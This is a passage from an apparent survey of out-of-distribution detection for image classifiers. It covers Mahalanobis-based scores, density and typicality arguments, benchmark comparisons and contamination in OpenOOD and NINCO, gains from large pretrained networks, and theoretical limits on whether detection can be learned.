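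Part of this advantage may come from dividing each feature vector by its length. Müller and Hein point out that nearly all vectors in a high-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length, but in many networks the lengths of feature vectors vary a lot, both between and within classes. Images with short feature vectors then get small Mahalanobis distances whether they are familiar or not. This explains why the distance often misses black or single-color images, which produce weak activations and hence short feature vectors.

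Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and Mahalanobis distances. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, this lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with an average of 48.9% for the nearest-neighbor score. On 17 simple tests with noise and other synthetic images, one network failed ten with the plain distance and none with the normalized one.

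The fix did not help three of the 44 networks. Two of them already had feature lengths about as even as a Gaussian would predict, which supports Müller and Hein's explanation.

For one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of OOD images, no better than chance. The normalized distance accepted 44.5%, and the nearest-neighbor score accepted 47.0%. On this network, at least, the varying lengths of the feature vectors hurt detection far more than the Gaussian assumption did.

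None of this removes dilution. Nearest-neighbor distance also sums squared differences over all the features. It doesn't rescale them by their usual variation, so larger, harmless differences can mask a shift in a feature that normally varies very little.

### Features that the network never learned

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve the problem, for two reasons. The first is that the features of OOD inputs may be indistinguishable from those of ID inputs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labeled 95% of test pictures correctly. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had needed features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have those features too, so it represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats.

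To estimate how much of the error comes from this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labeled features from both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same sources. It still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. This is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the two with a curved boundary, and earlier layers of the network may keep information that the final features have lost. But a detector trained without OOD examples is unlikely to do better than this classifier.

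The second reason is irrelevant features, another case of dilution. For four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformer-based networks, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier trained with OOD examples.

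The information needed to detect the new images was therefore often present, but a developer would not know which directions to use. Li and colleagues used the OOD images both to compute the directions and to choose how many to keep, so the 10-point gain assumes access to those images in advance. The choice also did not transfer to other kinds of images. On one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals significantly worse.

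Relative Mahalanobis distance is a way to guess the right directions from ID data alone. Li and colleagues found that, on the transformer-based networks, it performed little or no better than the plain distance on ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes worse.

### When foreign images are more probable

If the Gaussian is too crude, one could instead fit a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of its training data. Many such models can assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any input, and it seems natural to treat inputs with a low likelihood as unfamiliar.

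Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this on whole images and got the opposite of what they expected. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image:

| Model trained on | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
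| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

On average, the model assigned a far higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on. The gap was 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per picture, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in three quite different types of generative model, and averaging five separately trained models did not help. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

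The effect runs in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, because their pixels have roughly the same average values but vary less. A broad bell curve is highest in the middle, so data that cluster there get a higher density than the data the curve was fitted to. They acknowledge that their mathematics is a rough approximation, but they confirmed its prediction that making pictures grayer, which reduces the variation, raises their likelihood.

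A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), attributes the problem to confusing high density with typicality. Consider a Gaussian with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from it, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the center. The region where samples usually fall is called the "typical set", and a point at the origin would be very unusual because it lies far outside that region.

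The proposed test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a single input, it accepts x only if

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the model's own distribution and ε is a tolerance. House numbers can now count as strange because they are too probable. The follow-up reports that the test detected several of the hard cases.

Li and colleagues object that an input can be typical in one respect and atypical in another, so someone has to decide which property matters. The origin has a very atypical length, but its coordinates average 0, which is typical. The point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length, √1000, but its coordinates average 1, while those of real samples average within about 0.1 of zero.

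### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the trouble would remain even if we knew the true density. A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so it changes when we describe the same inputs in different coordinates. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of description for a one-dimensional input, then

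p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so small values are rare. We could equally well record x² or x⁴, since either determines x.

| Input | Density in terms of x | In terms of x² | In terms of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The input 0.1 is the strange one in the first description, neither input is strange in the second, and 0.9 is the strange one in the third, though the inputs themselves haven't changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can produce any ranking of inputs. It can also make every density equal, so the typicality test fails too.

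People rarely choose coordinates to sabotage a detector, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, but neural network features are coordinates chosen for classification. Mahalanobis distance stays the same after any invertible linear change of features, because V changes to compensate, but other changes can alter it. Dividing the features by their length changed the error rates of many networks by ten points or more, although this also discards information, so it is not purely a change of coordinates.

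A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both and cancels. If the background density in the example is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, the ratio at x = 0.1 is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. In terms of x⁴, the background density at that point becomes 250, and the ratio is 50 / 250, which is still 0.2. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind, because subtracting the two distances amounts to comparing the log density of the nearest class with that of all the training data.

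The ratio is also closer to what a detector should estimate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from an OOD source depends on p(x | OOD) / p(x), and Li and colleagues stress that knowing p(x) alone gives no information about the numerator. Using the ratio therefore requires guessing how anomalies are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but consider it an improvement because the guess is explicit. Using a density alone amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates are used to represent the data.

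Li and colleagues show how that default can mislead, using an example in which the training data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds accurately would rate a typical dog as 100 times stranger than a typical cat, which doesn't help detect animals that are neither.

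### Better density models can be worse detectors

In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, improving the density model barely improved detection, which suggests that low density is not the right notion of unfamiliarity. They replaced the Gaussians with flows, which are generative models that transform the data step by step into a simple distribution, and the AUROC rose only from 75% to 76%. A ratio of two flows gave 78%, still below the 81% from a ratio of two Gaussians.

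Li and colleagues found that a worse model of feature density can be better at detecting OOD inputs. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance. They then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance in steps toward the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. With each step, the model described ID features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

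At the end of this process, the score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues found that this distance did worse than Mahalanobis distance, but they used a smaller network and a different pair of image collections. A likely explanation is that dividing by the normal variation magnifies directions in which features hardly vary. If those directions carry no information about the new objects, as Ren and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, a model that underweights them will detect those objects better even though it fits the data worse.

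A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than a correct one. ID inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centered on 0 matches the ID distribution exactly and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's center far to the left makes it fit the data badly, but it then ranks inputs by how large they are, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. If the OOD inputs had been centered on −2 instead, the same model would have scored 0.08.

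A developer without OOD examples can check only how well a model of the features fits ID data, and that fit is evidently a poor guide to how well the model will detect OOD data. Müller and Hein's results seem to suggest otherwise, since normalizing the features improved both their fit to the Gaussian model and detection. But Müller and Hein changed the features, while Li and colleagues kept the features and changed the model.

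## How detectors fared on near and far shifts in image benchmarks

Researchers test detectors on collections of OOD images, and for the first few years each group picked its own. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021. They found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them, CIFAR-100 and the photographed house numbers in 57% each, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 56%. All four contain low-resolution pictures.

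Some popular test datasets also made the task too easy. Zhang and colleagues left LSUN-R and TIN-R out of OpenOOD because the images in them contain obvious artifacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the images show.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Researchers had presented ODIN and Mahalanobis distance as the best methods available, based on tests like these. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) checked whether the rankings held up when the detectors were compared under the same conditions. They trained one type of network, a ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers. They paired these with seven OOD collections and excluded pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16. They used no OOD images to choose the detectors' settings, and they repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training data.

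| Comparison by AUROC | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance is fairly clearly the best detector overall, though not on every dataset pair. With less data, it does worse than ODIN on most pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Tuning both methods' settings on OOD images did not stop their ranking from flipping between the large and small training sets.

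They also built two toy datasets of points in a plane to show that even careful engineering would not produce a detector that is best on every dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the training points, but also far from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is therefore more confident about them than about normal points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray normal points, and MSP reaches 100% while distance reaches only 32.5%. In both datasets, both approaches classify normal test points perfectly, so a developer could not tell from their accuracy which detector to use.

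Tajwar and colleagues concluded that the OOD detection problem may be too broad, and that researchers should look for narrower settings where one method is reliably best.

### A common benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 was the most thorough attempt to test all the methods the same way. Zhang and colleagues used four in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each of the smaller networks three times to measure random variation.

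For ImageNet, the near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist's plants, the textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-50:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9.2 |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 13.6 |
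| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 18.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 86.4% | 9.4 |
| Nearest neighbor | 71.1% | 90.2% | 19.1 |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 17.6 |

ASH, a 2023 method, prunes the network's late activations before computing an energy score. It improves on the AUROC of MSP, the 2016 baseline, by 10.5 points on far-OOD images and 2.2 points on near-OOD images. That removes about 71% of MSP's ranking errors on far-OOD images and 9% on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues say near-OOD detection improved more slowly because it is harder and because most researchers had designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

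The ImageNet gap is partly built in, since the near-OOD group consists of the collections that detectors found hard. On the CIFAR benchmarks, where the groups depend on content, the gap is much smaller:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% |
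| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% |

On CIFAR-100, MSP and energy do slightly worse on digits, textures and scenes than on pictures of other objects, so obviously foreign images are not always easier to detect. The near-OOD results on ImageNet are still informative because they are low in absolute terms. The best of these six scores has an AUROC of 78%, which means it ranks a familiar photograph as stranger than an unfamiliar one more than a fifth of the time.

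### Rankings that do not carry over

No detector was consistently best in OpenOOD. Among scores that work on an ordinary classifier, nearest-neighbor distance had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, but it did worse than MSP on ImageNet. ASH led on ImageNet but reached only 75.3% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, nearly 13 points below MSP.

Methods that change how the network is trained did worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 too. RotPred, which also teaches the network to recognize how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images. On ImageNet it scored 76.5%, about the same as plain MSP.

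How well a detector works also depends on the type of network. Zhang and colleagues tested two vision transformers, which classified ImageNet more accurately than the ResNet-50 (about 81% against 76%) but were not noticeably better at detection. ASH, which did best on the ResNet, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance suited them better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers had tailored most detection scores to networks like ResNets.

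Even the average over a group can hide which detector is better on each collection. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the ResNet-50 results for each far-OOD collection. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 89.8% on textures, compared with 82.4% for MSP. On iNaturalist's plants, it has 63.7% and MSP has 88.4%, so a developer who had tested only on textures would have picked the worse detector for plants.

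This has not changed much since. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents a 2026 method that performs well on average but does not lead on every dataset. The paper also reports strong dataset-specific biases in several older methods.

Ordinary training techniques produced one of the more reliable improvements. AugMix, which was not designed for detection, trains the classifier on randomly altered versions of its training images. Combining it with ASH raised the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in OpenOOD at the time. Zhang and colleagues guess that varied training images discourage the network from relying on superficial patterns that may also appear in OOD images.

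### Counting harmless changes as normal

In the tests so far, the normal images look just like the training images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, which they call full-spectrum detection. It adds three kinds of covariate-shifted images to the normal set: corrupted photographs, ImageNet objects in other styles such as drawings, and a fresh sample of ImageNet-like photographs. The OOD images stay the same. A good detector should now accept a drawing of a dog and still flag a photograph of an animal that the network never learned to recognize.

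Most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS, which sorts classes into groups before looking for outliers, lost the least, but it started lower and reached only 66.2%. The best combination Zhang and colleagues found, AugMix with a score that uses stored representations of training images, reached 69.7%.

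This is the image version of benign novelty, and the results are discouraging. But the ResNet-50 labeled only 54% of the enlarged set of normal images correctly, so many of the false alarms may have been on images it mislabeled, where a warning would have helped to catch the mistake.

### Tuning on the test outliers

Early detectors were tuned on OOD images from the test, and it was hard to say how much this had inflated their scores until Lee and Kang (2026) measured the effect in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, using 11 ImageNet networks and six types of CIFAR-100 network. They fitted each detector either using half of an OOD collection and tested it on the other half, or using all but one of the OOD collections and tested it on the one left out.

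| What was fitted | ImageNet, same / new collection | CIFAR-100, same / new collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% / 89.1% | 80.8% / 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% / 89.4% | 82.3% / 80.8% |
| A linear classifier on the features | 98.9% / 91.7% | 94.5% / 74.7% |

The first row is a score with no settings that compares the distance to the nearest class with the variation in distance across all classes. The linear classifier looks almost perfect on ImageNet when it has examples from the collection it is tested on. Most of the improvement disappears on a new collection, and on CIFAR-100 the classifier does worse than the score that used no OOD images.

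Lee and Kang attribute the inflation to the classifier learning to recognize a particular collection rather than novelty in general. It might learn, for instance, that the OOD images tend to lie close to the class "sea lion". To test this, they ran two fits on the same distances to the class means, but sorted the distances by size in one fit to remove the information about which distance belonged to which class. The unsorted fit gave more inflated results on every network. Adding parameters mattered much less. A network with over 100,000 parameters, fitted to 13 summary measures, gave less inflated results than the linear classifier on the full features.

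These results cast only slight doubt on most of the older literature. Choosing one constant on the images being tested adds only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and choosing it on OpenOOD's separate tuning images adds nothing measurable. There is more reason to doubt detectors with many fitted weights. Fitting them on more varied OOD data helps, since the inflation kept falling as Lee and Kang added collections, but some remained after they had added every collection they had.

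### Familiar objects in the OOD collections

A second fault in the benchmarks made detectors look worse than they were. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of the usual ImageNet OOD collections for objects from ImageNet's own thousand classes.

| OOD collection | Images containing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
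| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the picture contains an object from an ImageNet class. Many of the "striped" textures, for example, are zebras. That casts some doubt on the earlier finding that classifiers are overconfident about striped textures, because some of those confident labels may have been right.

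Recalcati and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem. A network trained on Places365 labels ImageNet's "alp" images as "mountain" and its "mountain tent" images as "campsite". The class names differ, so the usual procedure counts these images as OOD, but most users would be happy with the answers.

Contamination especially penalizes good networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognizes the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counts this as a failure to detect an OOD image. A ResNet-50 guesses "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counts as a successful detection. When they removed such images from Species, the share of OOD images that a vision transformer accepted as in-distribution fell by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance.

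SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet. A detector that separated the truly unfamiliar images perfectly but treated the other 41.6% like ordinary ImageNet photographs would have an AUROC on SSB-hard of 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 79%. Error in the test therefore probably explains some of the near/far gap in the ImageNet table.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to fix this. They checked all 5,879 images themselves and sorted them into 64 classes, so a detector's failures can be traced to specific classes. Their best combination was Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. (Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the six scores on OpenOOD's ResNet-50.) At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, this combination also accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks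 often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they mistook for bagels.

People also find fur seals hard to recognize, but the pictures contain enough information for a network of the same type to do it. A vision transformer trained to name the ImageNet-21k categories identified 92% of these pictures as fur seals.

Some detectors also failed on far shifts when tested on clean data. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as the plain black ones a broken camera might produce. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and a hybrid score called ViM each failed on several of these sets with at least 21 of 26 networks. With one common network, Mahalanobis distance treated every black, white and gray image as in-distribution. Normalizing the features fixes much of this, so these failures are less serious today than in 2023.

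### Appearance more than content

The third fault is that detectors can score well by picking up differences in appearance. Yang and colleagues kept these differences to a minimum in ImageNet-OOD. A version of ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source, but was 0.3 points worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine detectors beat MSP by even one point on ImageNet-OOD.

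The maximum logit and MSP ranked the unfamiliar images almost identically. The maximum logit did slightly better overall because it gave more normal scores to ImageNet photographs that the network had misclassified. Someone hoping to catch the network's mistakes would want those photographs to get less normal scores.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether detectors respond more to content or to appearance. They used sketches of ImageNet objects as the normal images and photographs from ImageNet-OOD as the OOD images. Every detector had an AUROC below 50%, meaning it tended to rate a sketch of a familiar object as stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. MSP came closest to chance, at 46.4%. Mahalanobis distance had 30.7% and nearest-neighbor distance 26.3%.

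Sketches are an extreme change, but a smaller one had a similar effect on a photograph of an ostrich. The original had a more normal energy score than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence, but its energy score was more normal than those of only 83.7% of the ImageNet-OOD images. With ViM, the figure fell to 61.6%.

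The detectors were also run on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a detector that measures unfamiliarity should do no better or worse than chance. The detectors did score at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but on corrupted photographs they tended to flag blurry images and to rate noisy ones as more normal than clean ones. This shows that a detector can score far from chance on some benchmarks without using anything the network has learned, though it doesn't prove that the same mechanism dominates in a trained network.

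### What large pretrained networks changed

Near-OOD detection improves a great deal when the underlying network has learned from much more data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. On this pair, relative Mahalanobis distance had reached an AUROC of 81% with an ordinary network, and the best published result was about 85%. Plain Mahalanobis distance on the features of the best transformer reached 96%, and even MSP reached 92%.

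For comparison, Fort and colleagues sorted the pictures by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. This suggests that little room for improvement was left on this test, although they don't claim that 96% is the best a person could do.

Pretraining alone did not explain the improvement:

| Network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | AUROC with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.7% |
| Larger ResNet | 90.1% |
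| MLP-Mixer (neither a ResNet nor a transformer) | 95.3% |
| Vision transformer | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer combined with a ResNet | 96.2% |

OpenOOD's transformers, trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, were no better than ResNets, so the type of network alone did not explain better detection either. Better detection seems to require both a suitable network and a large, varied collection of training images.

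These networks had almost certainly seen OOD classes such as CIFAR-10's dogs, ships and trucks while pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The classes were missing only from the final round of training. But two results suggest that this earlier exposure doesn't fully explain how well the networks detected them. Fort and colleagues tested a transformer pretrained without labels, and it still reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one that was pretrained with labels and had similar accuracy on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more with NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k, and they noticed no substantial difference.

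Fort and colleagues also tested detection on newly discovered classes. They trained networks on DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested whether the networks could flag classes discovered after 2016. Pretraining a transformer on DNA sequences raised the AUROC with Mahalanobis distance from about 65% to 77%, still far below the 96% on CIFAR.

By 2022, some researchers thought the popular tests had become too easy. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. Detectors that were nearly perfect on the standard pairs, including the vision transformers, consistently did worse on these pictures. But Mukhoti and colleagues used disagreement among several classifiers to decide whether a generated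 picture was outside the known classes, so their test may favor confusing pictures over new ones.

### The best scores in 2026

The improvement from pretraining has since carried over to ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet-21k before its final training on ImageNet, with 21 detectors. These are the results of the best detector for each collection:

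| OOD collection | AUROC | OOD images accepted (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures (far) | 94.1% | 21.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

The average is now 97.6% on the three far-OOD collections and 94.7% on the two near-OOD ones, a gap of about 3 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the score is 96.2%, compared with around 80% for older networks. The ResNet-50 table is therefore no longer a good reason for pessimism.

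These figures are somewhat inflated, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors for each collection after seeing the results. Oddly, the 92.7% on SSB-hard is well above the 79% that a detector could reach if it treated the contaminated images as normal, so the detector must be flagging many pictures that contain ImageNet objects. Perhaps the main object in those pictures is unfamiliar and the ImageNet object is in the background, but it is hard to know how much of the 92.7% to count as success.

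Detectors built on large pretrained networks do not always score this well. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP, a network that links images and text, to compare each image with the names of known classes and of other things. Its AUROC is 84.2% on NINCO and the same on the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair, where Fort and colleagues had reached 96% five years earlier.

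The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet itself, so they don't differ from it in style or source. EVA02-L accepts 65% of them, nearly four times its rate on NINCO. The images are unusually hard because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each one for a member of its labeled class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, so the result is a better guide to worst-case performance than to typical performance.

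Rozumnyi and colleagues also used it to find out what the detectors were missing. They took SigLIP2-g, another network that links images and text, and scored each image by how much better it matched the names of ImageNet's classes than a list of other names. The share of OOD images accepted depended heavily on that list:

| Names of other things given to the detector | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|
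| None | 71.8% |
| A general dictionary | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each ImageNet class, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the 522 new kinds of object | 6.0% |

Fort and colleagues found the same effect with CLIP in 2021, when adding the names of CIFAR-10's classes raised its AUROC on the CIFAR-100 pair from 69.5% to 94.7%. These networks can evidently distinguish new objects from old ones when given the right names. The 51.3% is the relevant figure for objects that nobody has foreseen.

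## Why the failures persist

Detectors built on large pretrained networks do much better than earlier ones, but they still miss many unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix this. They call using an ordinary classifier to detect OOD inputs "a wholly misspecified enterprise", because the classifier is never trained to tell whether an input is OOD.

### The misspecification argument

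The argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. A network that sorts cars from trucks may need to represent size and shape, but it has no use for fur.
2. The property that makes an input foreign may be one that the classifier has no use for. Fur would give away a dog among the vehicles.
3. No score computed from the features can recover a property that the features lack. If h(x) = h(x′), every function of the features gives x and x′ the same score. The logits are a function of the features too, so scores based on logits have the same limit.

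Step 3 is a matter of logic. Step 1 is more open to doubt, because networks often learn more than they need, and a network with a thousand classes needs to represent many features, such as fur, feathers and wheels. These may be enough to distinguish many new objects from old ones. So the argument shows that detection isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that detection usually fails.

Irrelevant features remain a problem even in a network with rich features, because ID data do not show which features will matter. Combining several scores does not supply this information. When Li and colleagues added MSP to Mahalanobis distance, the combined score helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

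### How much error no score can remove

Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on features labeled as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. They call this classifier an oracle and use one minus its AUROC as a measure of the irreducible error.

They ran this test on twelve networks of increasing size. On ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error, which is the share of pairs the oracle ranks wrongly even with labeled examples of the new objects, fell very slowly and was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2 model.

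The best of six standard detectors did worse than the oracle at every network size. Li and colleagues again closed much of that gap by using OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, so irrelevant features remain a problem even in large networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiment with names also suggests this.

The 5% applies only to one network's features, and other networks can do better. The best detector on EVA02-L misranked only 3.8% of pairs on ImageNet-OOD, without using a classifier trained on those images. However, EVA02-L's pretraining included ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

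Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data made more difference, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. Some of the benefit of scale therefore probably comes from having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects, though Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on NINCO make it unlikely that this is the whole benefit.

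Labels are not essential to the improvement either. Zhang and colleagues took a DINOv2 network, pretrained without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. The resulting model beat a fully supervised network of the same type and size in all their OOD comparisons.

### What learning theory rules out

These experiments concern particular networks. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any learning procedure could come with a guarantee. They consider a family of problems, each pairing an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for that family if some procedure, given only ID samples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector as the number of samples grows. The same rate must hold for every problem in the family.

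This is impossible if the family contains every pairing, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose that 10% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs look exactly alike, and that the rest are easy to tell apart. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, flagging the ambiguous inputs causes errors on 0.1(1 − π) of all inputs, and accepting them causes errors on 0.1π. Flagging is better only when π is above one half. ID samples carry no information about π, so no procedure can make the right choice for every value of π.

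Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on π. With AUROC, the difficulty is that different OOD sources can require different rankings. If one source produces images that resemble the blurry normal ones and another produces images that resemble the dark normal ones, the best ranking for the first is not the best for the second.

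Detection can fail even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, because any finite sample of normal inputs leaves gaps, and a gap might contain either OOD inputs or normal inputs that the sample missed. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain impossible even if the procedure may choose any detector and take as many samples as each problem requires. In one of their constructions, the correct detector accepts every point on a line segment except one, and no procedure can identify the missing point from a finite number of normal points. They also show that no procedure can keep its expected error below π(1 − π) on every problem without overlap, where π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are OOD.

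Detection becomes possible under further assumptions, and Garov and Chaudhuri give a procedure for each of these cases:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | How to detect OOD inputs |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart | Accept anything within τ of a training example |
| The density of ID inputs changes no faster than a known limit | Estimate the density and accept regions where it is high enough |
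| The density of OOD inputs changes no faster than a known limit | Accept anything very close to a training example |
| The ID region is convex and its inputs have a density | Accept anything that lies between training examples |

The first row is a formal version of far-OOD detection, and its procedure is close to the nearest-neighbor score. The next two rows cover some near-OOD problems. Both work because a density that changes gradually must be low near the edge of its region, so few inputs lie there.

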